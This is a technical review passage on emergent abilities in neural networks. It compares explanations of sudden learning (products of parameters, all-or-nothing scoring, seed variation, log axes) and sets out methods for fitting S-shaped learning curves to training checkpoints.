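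Howe also tested the rule on 15 models that could not learn induction, because they had only one layer or their training data contained no repetition, and it gave no false alarms. But in another artificial language, where looking at the previous token was useful in itself, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn induction. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring a small improvement in the model's handling of repeated sequences.

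*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, July 2026) applied a proportional rule to full language models. Using five Pythia models, Dong estimated that the time when induction appears is 1.241 times the time when the previous-token head forms. Dong then used this fixed ratio to forecast when induction would appear in six other Pythia models. All six forecasts were within 25% of the measured time, with a median error of 5.0%. A second version used only a single attention score from step 512, after 0.36% of training, when none of the models yet showed induction. It also succeeded on all six, with a median error of 12.8%.

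As a control, Dong repeated the calculation with 200 randomly chosen heads. The error was 42.5% for these heads, compared with 8.7% for the previous-token head, so the result depends on which head is used.

The test was easier than the hit rate suggests. Five of the six models were versions of Pythia trained on data with duplicates removed. Howe found that the five Pythia models in a separate test had all acquired induction by step 1,000, about 2.1 billion tokens into training, although none had it at the previous checkpoint, step 512. Any more exact time is an interpolation. A fixed guess of step 715 would be at most 40% off for every model that acquires induction between those checkpoints. The random-head control doesn't show how much the forecasts improve on such a guess.

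Dong also acknowledges that the forecasts made in advance cover only induction, and that the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and came from two families. Dong adds that the previous-token head was a convenient choice because earlier research had already identified its role.

### Is the timing unpredictable in principle?

Dong presents these forecasts as a counterexample to *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that some skills appear without warning. Lavie and colleagues analysed a single attention head learning to copy the previous token. With standard softmax attention, the trained head spread its attention evenly when the training set was small. At about 300 training sequences, the best solution switched abruptly to copying, and the loss dropped with it. They called this onset "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities".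 With linear attention, copying developed gradually as the dataset grew, so its progress was measurable.

The two results don't conflict. Lavie and colleagues studied how the outcome of training changes with dataset size, and their theory describes which solution the data favour, not how a model approaches it over time. Dong used early checkpoints to make forecasts about the same run.

Lavie and colleagues also studied a different part of induction from Dong. The copying head they analysed is the previous-token head, and Dong's forecast starts from that head's development. Even if the head formed without any warning, its development could still be used to predict induction.

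### What researchers must know in advance

Most of these methods work only for a skill that researchers have already chosen to look for, and some require knowing how the model performs it.

| Method | What researchers must know about the skill |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating skill strength | Its correct outputs and the number of factors |
| PassUntil | How to check an answer |
| Finetuning | Examples to train on |
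| Restricted and excluded loss | The algorithm in the finished network |
| Inserting attention patterns | The patterns in a later checkpoint |
| Previous-token score | A component that forms before the skill |
| Largest change in any weight | Nothing |

The largest weight change shows that a network is learning something, but not which skill. In a network with several skills, the common ones would probably determine the largest change and hide slow progress on a rare one.

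Howe's attempt at a general warning signal also failed. In grokking experiments, a measure that required no knowledge of the correct answers at first appeared to give 34,200 steps' warning. It then raised false alarms in new runs that never learned the general rule, and it responded mostly to Howe's changes to the training procedure. Component-based forecasts have been more reliable, but as Howe notes, most of the abilities that developers want to anticipate have no known precursor.

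## Sudden learning versus sudden-looking scores

A plateau followed by a rapid rise can come from how a model learns or from how researchers score it. In the product model, the skill itself grows abruptly, even though skill strength is a continuous measure. A model that improves steadily can show a similar curve if its score gives no credit for partly correct answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this kind of scoring explains many of the emergent abilities reported in language models.

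### How an all-or-nothing score creates a jump

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If token errors are independent, the chance of earning the point is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers with all ten tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
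| 0.98 | 0.2 | 82% |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.98, an increase of less than a quarter, the score rises more than sevenfold. Many tests are also small, which makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 has a 91% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so it seems to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. If errors tend to occur in the same answers, more answers are entirely correct than the table predicts, up to 80% at a per-token accuracy of 0.80.

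To get a curve against model size, they assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the parameter count $N$. The chance of getting $L$ tokens right is then

$$P(N) = e^{-L\,(c/N)^{\gamma}},$$

where $c$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. Hu and colleagues' formula for their PassUntil results has the same form. Since success rose faster than that on some of their tasks, this simple version of the scoring explanation doesn't cover every case.

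In this formula, a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models by a factor of $L^{1/\gamma}$, without making it steeper on a logarithmic size axis. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a ten-token answer needs a model 100 times as large as a one-token answer does for the same accuracy. A graph covering a limited range of sizes may therefore show only the top of the curve for short answers and the sudden-looking rise for long ones.

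Multiple-choice tests create jumps differently, because a question counts as correct once the right option becomes the most probable one, even if its probability has risen only slightly. Averaging over many questions smooths these jumps unless most questions become correct at about the same time. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao models the score as the share of cases in which a smoothly changing quantity exceeds a threshold.

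### Two meanings of "multiplicative"

Researchers use "multiplicative" for two different causes of a steep curve. The product model multiplies its parameters together, which changes how it learns. In the ten-token example, the multiplication happens in the score, after the model has answered, and doesn't affect training.

Success rates can also multiply across component skills. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained image-generating diffusion models on simple shapes that varied in colour and size. They then asked for a small blue triangle, a combination missing from the training data. Three classifiers estimated the probabilities that each image had the right shape, the right colour and the right size, and the score was the product of the three.

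This score stayed low and then jumped, while a score that added up the three components rose more smoothly. The model had learned to control shape and size well before it could reliably change the colour. If two components have a probability of 0.95 and the third has 0.10, the product is 0.09 and the average is 0.67. Raising the third to 0.95 takes the product to 0.86, so the combined score stays low until the model learns the last component.

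Okawa and colleagues consider the additive score, rather than the all-or-nothing one, misleading because it gives partial credit for a small red triangle when they asked for something else. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute concerns what a score means for mastery of a task as well as the score's mathematical form. An all-or-nothing score can be the right measure of usefulness but a poor guide to how learning happens.

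Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula. If a model has a probability $p$ of learning each of $n$ component skills at every time step, the chance that it has learned all of them after $t$ steps is

$$\big(1 - (1-p)^t\big)^n.$$

For small $p$, the expression in the large brackets is nearly the additive model's curve, $1 - e^{-pt}$. An additive model can therefore appear to have a plateau if success requires several things to go right at once.

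The next table compares the two causes using the earlier worked example ($S = 1$, $\eta p = 0.005$ and a starting strength of 0.001 for the product model), with skill strength as the per-token accuracy.

| Model and score | Step at 10% | Step at 50% | Step at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, one token | 21 | 139 | 461 |
| Additive, all ten tokens | 316 | 541 | 912 |
| Product, one token | 471 | 691 | 910 |
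| Product, all ten tokens | 826 | 954 | 1,145 |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse because both curves stay near zero for hundreds of steps and reach 90% at almost the same time. But the additive model improves fastest during that apparent plateau.

### The evidence from rescoring

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When an answer had four or five digits, exact accuracy appeared to jump with model size. The same outputs showed smooth improvement when rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer.

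They also generated more test questions. Even the smallest model then scored above chance on exact accuracy, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the calculation predicts. This is good evidence that some apparent plateaus came from tests that were too small to detect weak performance. The evidence that accuracy improves smoothly with model size is more limited, because only four models were tested, with none between the two largest, which differed in size by a factor of 26.

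Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks. Possible emergence appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred scores. In a separate list of abilities that a researcher had labelled emergent by hand, over 92% of cases used exact matching or multiple-choice grading. That percentage would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two scores.

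Their automatic test for emergence could also miss jumps. It divides the overall range of a model family's scores by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The result, 85/10 = 8.5, falls below the cutoff despite the jump at the end. The survey also objects that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic, remains discontinuous when measured in other ways.

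In their last experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues created apparent emergence in image models that showed none under the usual measures. For instance, small networks called autoencoders became steadily better at reconstructing pictures as they grew. When the score counted only reconstructions with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

These experiments show that a score can create a jump, but not that scores create every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have genuine emergent abilities and that both explanations could be true. Their evidence also concerns model size, whereas the product of parameters matters mainly for training time.

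### Thresholds in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested each one about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each for a set number of tokens.

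On 12 English and Chinese tests, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. Scores on eight tests improved from the beginning. The other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These were the multiple-choice exams MMLU (in English) and C-Eval (in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, summed over the options. Lower is better, but a model's score can improve without the model having learned to answer the questions.

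On four-option questions with evenly distributed correct answers, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so Du and colleagues count only scores below 0.75 as progress.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that apparent jumps on some multiple-choice tasks by LaMDA, a family of Google language models, disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues use the same argument against this result, saying that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on the four tasks shown. This depends on their guess that the published scores were divided by the number of options.

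Their results are better evidence that improvement starts late than that it is rapid, because scores past the threshold climbed gradually as the loss fell. The continuous measures covered only the two exams, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the plateau on the word problems, which require the model to get several steps right.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar link to pretraining loss. Larger models learned to recall earlier sequences after fewer training examples, but models of most sizes did so at nearly the same loss. This result supports using loss to predict when a skill will appear, but it doesn't explain what happens inside the model at that point.

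### Jumps that depend on the training run

In a more recent reply to both sides, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied differences between training runs. At each model size, they trained 200 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models generalising well to the longer numbers and others poorly.

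Most graphs of emergence use one run per model size. If the run at one size fails and the run at the next size up succeeds, the graph shows a jump, even though the chance of success may have risen only slightly. Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy across seeds rose fairly smoothly, while the most common result jumped. Models needed a minimum size to succeed, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

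The two groups remained under a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer. Zhao and colleagues found the same in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They randomized the weights of the last attention layer and output layer in the 0.5-billion-parameter version, then trained it further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Across 80 repetitions, some models scored near 0% and others at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The losses on the correct answers also formed more than one group (*p* < 0.001 in a test for multiple peaks).

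The near-zero group had failed to learn the answer format, so the skill that appeared abruptly in this experiment was largely the ability to give a valid multiple-choice answer. Learning the format may also have contributed to the MMLU threshold in Du and colleagues' models, because even the probability of the correct option depends partly on how well the model has learned the format.

In a product model, random starting weights also make some runs take off later than others. These delays can't fully explain the addition results, because Zhao and colleagues trained those models until they converged on the training task. Given enough time, almost every run of the multilinear model learns a skill if the model includes that skill's function. Networks that must find their own features can apparently settle on a different solution.

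*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) addresses the dispute with several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use. These measures changed abruptly at the same point in training, which would be surprising if the formula for one score had caused the jump.

### When averaging hides real jumps

A smooth average may combine many sharp drops, as it did in the parity experiments. Concluding from such an average that nothing happened suddenly is the opposite mistake.

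The loss on a single task can also fall in several jumps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* describes tasks that require two parities, one specific to the task and one shared with other tasks. In the case shown, the network learned the specific parity first. This determined the answer for half of the inputs, so the loss dropped to an intermediate level and stayed there until the network learned the shared parity, when it dropped again. With enough steps at different times, even the loss on one example could look smooth.

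Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to separate such steps. It first finds directions in parameter space along which the loss curves strongly. For each example $x$, it then estimates how much of the change in loss comes from movement along each direction $b$:

$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \big(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big).$$

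The full method adds a correction for curvature. It groups examples whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction, because they probably rely on the same skill.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping output digits by their ordinary loss curves recovered each digit's position in the answer, but not whether it required carrying a 1. Only 51% of the digits in the purest group involved a carry, compared with 97% when POLCA was used. POLCA found this skill without anyone specifying carrying in advance.

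They also report that 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after the overall loss had flattened, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. This is weaker evidence for sudden learning, because they date a breakthrough to the moment when improvement speeds up most, and even a gradual curve has such a moment.

In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups for particular grammatical constructions, some of which improved suddenly along one direction while their total loss fell smoothly. The choice of directions affects the results, and Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice as an open question. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, which has limited it to small models.

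### Logarithmic axes

A logarithmic time axis can make steady learning look sudden without any change to the score. The additive model improves fastest at the very beginning of training, but its curve on such an axis is S-shaped. With the same settings as before, the skill strengths at equally spaced points on the axis are:

| Training step | Additive model | Product model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
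| 10 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.393 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.957 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the logarithmic axis, steps 1 to 10 take up as much room as steps 1,000 to 10,000. This stretches the start of training into what looks like a plateau. The additive curve is steepest on this axis at step 200, when skill strength has already reached 63%.

A linear time axis removes this false plateau. The ratio of the time when a skill reaches 90% to the time when it reaches 10% also distinguishes the two models on either axis. Graphs against model size are harder to redraw, because the sizes often span several orders of magnitude and a linear axis would squeeze most of the points together.

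### Tests that tell the two apart

Three kinds of test can help to separate a sudden change in the model from a sudden-looking score.

| Test | If the skill itself grows abruptly | If only the score is abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same outputs with a continuous measure | The plateau and rapid rise remain | The improvement is gradual |
| Follow one example through one training run | Its continuous score jumps | Its continuous score improves gradually |
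| Copy a component from a later checkpoint into an earlier one | The right component can restore much of the skill | The continuous score changes little, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar |

Rescoring should use a measure that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and has a known chance level. Du and colleagues point out that the probability of a correct option can rise because the model has learned to produce that kind of text, which makes the wrong options more probable too.

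Even a continuous measure can hide a real jump or create a false one. In the product model, $\ln(R/(S-R))$ rises in a straight line throughout training, so a plot of this quantity alone would show no takeoff. A false jump can appear when a language model converts its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, if the first token's score minus the second's rises steadily from −5 to 5, the first token's probability follows a logistic curve from 0.7% to 99.3%. A logistic curve in a token's probability is therefore not enough to identify a product of parameters.

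Baherwani and colleagues avoided the effects of averaging by following single examples and runs in Pythia, tracking the probability of the correct next token for one prompt at a time. In the runs they plotted, this probability stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, and different seeds learned the same task at different times. This rules out averaging over examples and exact matching of long answers as the cause. It remains unclear whether the underlying token scores also jumped, and the checkpoints may be too far apart to show a gradual rise between them.

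**Intervening on components** tests what caused the change. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, distinguishes two kinds of intervention. Inserting a component's activity from a successful run tests whether that activity is enough to restore the skill, and removing the component tests whether the skill needs it. Baherwani and colleagues used the first kind when they transplanted attention patterns, as described earlier.

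For a product of parameters, the most informative version changes two components separately and then together. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are both 0.1 and will both end at 1, so the skill strength $ab$ is 0.01. Setting either one to 1 raises the strength to 0.1, a gain of 0.09. Setting both to 1 raises it to 1, a gain of 0.99, while the two separate gains sum to only 0.18. If the components contributed additively, the joint gain would equal the sum of the separate gains.

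This comparison also needs a continuous measure, because an all-or-nothing score can make additive gains look multiplicative. On ten-token answers, raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.89 raises the score by 20 percentage points, while an equal gain from 0.89 to 0.98 raises it by 51. Researchers should also test each component skill separately, because Okawa and colleagues' component skills would show the same kind of interaction as a product of parameters.

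Both causes can affect the same curve. When the product model is scored on all ten tokens, its score rises from 10% to 90% between steps 826 and 1,145. Scoring it by token makes the rise earlier and somewhat slower, between steps 471 and 910, but the plateau remains. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation would then account for about 350 steps of the delay before the score reaches 10%, and the product of parameters would account for most of the rest.

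## Fitting S-shaped curves to language-model checkpoints

If a learning curve still shows a plateau and a rapid rise with a continuous score, its shape is evidence about the cause. The additive model and the product models with two or three factors each predict a different curve, and researchers can fit these curves to the scores of a language model's saved checkpoints. However, a good fit alone does not identify the cause.

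### The procedure

1. Choose a continuous measure. Skill strength is best if the skill has a known function. For language models, researchers often use the probability $P$ of the correct token, or its surprisal, $-\log_2 P$, which falls as the model's predictions improve.
2. Set a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of an untrained model or of random guessing, and the ceiling is the score once the model has fully learned the skill. Then convert each score into $y$, the share of the distance from floor to ceiling that the model has covered.
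3. Choose a time axis. The additive and product models make their predictions in ordinary training time. Logarithmic time is more convenient for comparing skills that emerge at very different times, because curves that are stretched copies of one another have the same slope on that axis.
4. Fit the midpoint and the slope. The midpoint $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which $y = 0.5$. The slope $b$ is the rate at which the log-odds, $\ln(y/(1-y))$, increase.
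5. Estimate the uncertainty. Fit each random seed separately and report how much the results vary. Also report the gap between the checkpoints on either side of the midpoint, since the data can't locate it more precisely than that.

For example, suppose $y$ is 0.2 at step 550 and 0.8 at step 830. The log-odds rise from −1.39 to 1.39 in 280 steps, so the slope is about 0.0099 per step and the midpoint is step 690. With more checkpoints, fitting the curve to $y$ by least squares is better, because the log-odds magnify small errors near the floor and the ceiling.

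Baherwani and colleagues estimated a skill's emergence time as halfway between the last checkpoint without it and the first checkpoint with it. They repeated this for ten seeds at each model size, and some seeds of the smaller models never learned the task. Leaving out such runs makes the typical emergence time look too early. Dong calculated medians for small transformers by counting runs that had not learned the task as later than all the others. Ignoring those runs had made the medians 15% to 19% too low.

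The definition of emergence also affects the result. Dong's forecasts of induction had a median error of 4.4% to 13.0%, depending on the threshold and on how Dong interpolated between checkpoints.

### The candidate curves

In ordinary time, the logistic curve is

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}.$$

A product of two equal factors gives this curve, with $b = 2\eta pS$. The logistic curve in logarithmic time is

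$$y = \frac{1}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the slope of the log-odds against $\ln t$. None of the product models gives this curve exactly. It can arise when a score averages many skills with different learning times. The additive curve is

$$y = 1 - e^{-ct}, \qquad c = \eta p.$$

For three equal factors, there is no simple formula for $y$ at a given time, but there is one for the time at which the skill reaches a given $y$. With $u = y^{1/3}$ and a starting value of $u_0$,

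$$\eta p S^{4/3}\,t = F(u) - F(u_0),$$

$$F(u) = -\frac{1}{u} + \frac{1}{6}\ln\frac{1+u+u^2}{(1-u)^2} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\arctan\frac{2u+1}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

A computer can fit this curve by solving for $u$ at each checkpoint.

### The time-ratio test

Let $t_{10}$, $t_{50}$ and $t_{90}$ be the times at which a skill reaches 10%, 50% and 90% of its target scale. In the additive model,

$$\frac{t_{90}}{t_{10}} = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln(10/9)} \approx 22,$$

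whatever the learning rate, skill frequency or target scale. With two equal factors, the ratio depends on the starting strength:

$$\frac{t_{90}}{t_{10}} = \frac{K + \ln 9}{K - \ln 9}, \qquad K = \ln\!\left(\frac{S}{R(0)} - 1\right).$$

For $R(0)/S = 0.001$, it is about 1.9. This corresponds to steps 910 and 471 in the earlier worked example.

A low ratio is evidence of a plateau, but it doesn't determine the number of factors. Three equal factors also give a ratio of 1.9 if the skill starts at 1.3% of its target. A second ratio, $(t_{90} - t_{50})/(t_{50} - t_{10})$, separates the two cases by comparing the second half of the takeoff with the first. For products of equal factors, it hardly depends on the starting strength. In the table, both products start at $0.001S$.

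| Curve | $t_{90}/t_{10}$ | Second half of takeoff relative to first | Mechanism it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 22 | 2.7 | One parameter, or two very unequal factors |
| Logistic in time | 1.9 | 1 | Two equal factors |
| Three-factor | 1.25 | 0.69 | Three equal factors |
| Logistic in log time, $\beta = 1$ | 81 | 9 | A wide spread of learning times, among others |

Setting the ceiling too low can make the number of factors look too high. Suppose that training in the two-factor example stops at step 691, when the skill is at half strength, and a researcher takes that strength as the ceiling. The second half of the apparent takeoff then lasts only 0.49 times as long as the first, so the skill looks like a product of three or more factors.

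### The slope-midpoint test

The two-factor model also predicts a relationship between slope and midpoint. Its midpoint is $K/(2\eta pS)$ and its slope is $2\eta pS$, so

$$b\,t_{\text{mid}} = \ln\!\left(\frac{S}{R(0)} - 1\right).$$

The learning rate and skill frequency cancel out when the slope is multiplied by the midpoint. In the worked example, the slope is 0.01 per step and the midpoint is step 691, so the product is 6.91. A skill ten times rarer has a slope of 0.001 and a midpoint of step 6,907, which also gives 6.91. If all skills start at the same fraction of their target scales, they should therefore have the same product.

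A shared value is only weak evidence for a product model, because any curves that are stretched copies of one another share a value, including the additive model's curves. The size of the value is more informative, since it implies a starting strength that researchers can compare with a measurement from the first checkpoint. This comparison is approximate, because a 10% error in a value near 7 changes the implied starting strength by a factor of two.

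The test also assumes that learning begins at step zero. If the skill in the example can't start growing until step 1,000, because the model must learn something else first, its midpoint moves to step 1,691 and $b\,t_{\text{mid}}$ rises to 16.9. The test would then wrongly give a starting strength of about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ of the target.

On a logarithmic time axis, the slope at the midpoint equals $b\,t_{\text{mid}}$. A two-factor skill that starts at a thousandth of its target should therefore have a slope of nearly 7, while an additive skill has a slope of about 1.4.

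### Sparse checkpoints

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, fitted logistic curves in the logarithm of training time to ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They used least squares to find each curve's floor, ceiling, midpoint and slope. They found that the model learned formal grammar after about 10 billion tokens of training, before most of its improvement on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

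The checkpoints ran from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens, each with roughly 2.5 times as much training as the one before. The takeoff of the two-factor example could fit between two consecutive checkpoints, in which case a log-time slope of 7 would look the same as a slope of 70. Checkpoints this far apart are enough to put skills in order, but they give only a lower limit on the slope of a fast rise.

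Researchers with noisy or irregular curves often use simpler methods. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy crossed a threshold. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes fitting three connected straight lines and taking the first join as the emergence point. That join marks the start of the rise, so it comes earlier than a logistic midpoint. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) recommends smoothing a curve of unknown form without assuming a formula. All three methods can estimate when a skill emerges, but they don't test a mechanism for it.

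### Learning-rate schedules

The formulas assume a constant learning rate, whereas language models usually train with a rate that rises during warm-up and then falls. During a linear warm-up, the sum of the learning rates so far grows as the square of the number of steps. If the whole curve falls within the warm-up, each time ratio therefore becomes its square root. The additive model's ratio drops from 22 to 4.7, which makes its rise look much more sudden. A falling learning rate instead stretches the end of the curve.

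For plain gradient descent, the solution is to replace the step count with the summed learning rate. This is only a rough correction for models trained with Adam, which also changes how skill strength grows.

### Scores that are not proportional to strength

Accuracy can produce an S-shaped curve from steady improvement. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, describe a common forecasting method that treats accuracy as a logistic function of pretraining loss $\mathcal{L}$:

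$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-b(\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L})}} + d.$$

Suppose the loss falls by a constant amount $m$ each time $\ln t$ increases by 1, with no plateau or takeoff. This formula then makes accuracy exactly logistic in log time, with $\beta = bm$.

Surprisal is continuous, but it can hide a plateau. If the probability of the correct token equals skill strength, the token's surprisal falls linearly during a two-factor plateau. The following table gives $t_{90}/t_{10}$ when that probability rises from 0.001 to 1.

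| Quantity fitted | Two-factor model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.9 | 22 |
| Surprisal | 10 | About 700 |

A ratio measured from surprisal therefore can't be compared directly with 1.9 or 22.

### Averages over different midpoints

Averaging over skills makes a takeoff look slower. Suppose the five parity skills, whose midpoints span a factor of 13, each follow a two-factor curve with a time ratio of 1.9. The average of their strengths passes 10% when the first skill is about half learned and 90% when the last skill is about half learned, which gives a time ratio of about 14. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the additive model was more accurate.

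This is why the procedure fits each seed separately. Averaging the seeds first would turn differences in their midpoints into a shallower slope.

### Learning curves for words

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, fitted sigmoid learning curves to 611 words from a checklist of young children's vocabulary. They trained four models, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, for a million steps each and evaluated them at 208 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they averaged each word's surprisal over up to 512 occurrences in text the models had not trained on. For each word, they then fitted a sigmoid to this average as a function of the logarithm of the training step.

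They defined the time of acquisition as the point where the fitted curve crossed halfway between the surprisal of random guessing and the lowest surprisal the model reached. The sigmoid's own midpoint would have been unreliable because the data sometimes covered only part of the curve. For the word "for" in one model, the fitted upper limit was 156,753.5 bits, although random guessing gives 14.9 bits. The fitted midpoint was $10^{-9.6}$ steps, effectively before training began.

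Word frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in acquisition times. These percentages don't measure how well the sigmoids fit the learning curves.

Many of the curves had two stages. The models first learned how common each word was and only later learned to use the surrounding words. For a rare word such as "lollipop", the first stage made predictions worse than random guessing. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) also reports a plateau between the two stages and uses a sum of two sigmoids instead. The height of the plateau closely matched the surprisal of a guess based only on word frequency.

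A word's individual occurrences are harder to fit than its average. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed a million tokens, each in its own context, through five training runs with 222 checkpoints per run. They replaced the sigmoid with a flexible curve of 25 segments because surprisal often rose and fell several times.

Most of these irregularities were repeatable, not random noise. For a typical token, the curves from two runs were closer to each other than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves, and often had peaks and dips in the same places. A single sigmoid would miss these features, including periods when the model became worse at predicting a token. Acquisition times were also fairly consistent between runs, with a correlation of 0.84.

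Frank (2026) measured slopes more recently in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. Frank trained small GPT-2 models on 24 million words of English from recordings of children and the adults around them, then fitted log-time logistic curves to the surprisal of 609 words. Across training checkpoints, the slopes clustered around 1. Frank also trained separate models on datasets of different sizes. In the paper's detailed comparison, the median slope was 1.16, and half of the words had slopes between 0.93 and 1.46. These figures appear to come from the models trained on different dataset sizes.

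A slope of 1.16 corresponds to a 90%-to-10% ratio of about 44. In the surprisal calculation above, the two-factor model gave 10 and the additive model about 700, so the typical word lies between them. Each curve also averages about 50 contexts, which would make a set of steep curves look shallower. In Frank's simulations of children's word learning, averaging over children reduced the fitted slopes to 57–98% of their true values.

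The words' slopes are fairly similar, as the slope-midpoint test requires. But a two-factor skill with $b\,t_{\text{mid}} = 1.16$ would have started at 24% of its full strength. Frank's fits therefore don't support a separate two-factor product for each word, although the model could still learn some individual uses of a word that way. Testing this would require fitting the probability of the correct token separately for each context.

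### Breaking training into quantized units

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* looks for separate units of learning without assuming an S-shaped curve. In its main experiment, a small transformer learned to turn numerals into words, such as "346" into "three hundred forty six". It trained for 5,000 steps on 300 numbers below one million.

The method estimates how much each update improves each prediction. For prediction $e$ and a layer with parameters $\theta$, the estimated improvement between two checkpoints is

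$$P(e,t) = \Lambda_t\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_e \cdot \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}},$$

where $\Lambda_t$ is the summed learning rate over the interval. The result is positive when the update that lowers the training loss also helps with prediction $e$. The method then approximates these values by a small number of units:

$$P(e,t) \approx \sum_q a_q(e)\,\rho_q(t).$$

Each $a_q(e)$ is 1 if unit $q$ contributes to the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The curve $\rho_q(t)$ shows when the model learns the unit and can have any shape, as long as it never becomes negative.

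This gave 13 units. The model learned three of them almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint and most of the rest between about steps 250 and 1,500. The 13 units' average learning curve had a correlation of 0.991 with the improvement in loss on new examples. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two curves that rise over the same period tend to be highly correlated.

The units explained between 45% and 53% of the squared variation in $P$, depending on the layer. The same number of components without the restrictions explained 75% to 79%. Part of the difference arises because the units can't represent updates that made some predictions worse. A simplified model built from the units predicted the same next token as the transformer 84.7% of the time.

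The decomposition is a useful description of the network, but it captures only about half of the variation. It doesn't test for a product of parameters, and it has not yet been applied to natural language.

The same work also shows how a high $R^2$, the share of variation that a fitted curve explains, can be misleading. In one of its parity experiments, a single power law for loss against training data had an exponent of 0.29, and $R^2$ was about 0.90 across experiments of this kind. Fitting the earlier and later halves of the data separately gave exponents of 0.43 and 0.12, so no single exponent described the whole curve. The same check is just as simple for a logistic fit to a learning curve.

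### Smooth averages without a product

In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team found an almost perfect sigmoid that a product of trainable parameters could not have caused. They gave five AI agents 134 long tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific research and mathematics, with 12 hours per task to improve their solutions through tests and feedback. The time axis measures hours of work by models that had already finished training, so gradient descent played no part in the improvement.

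The team averaged each agent's best score so far over all the tasks and fitted the average with a logistic function of log time with an adjustable ceiling. The mean $R^2$ was 0.998. A fit to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining scores with a root-mean-square error of at most one point out of 100.

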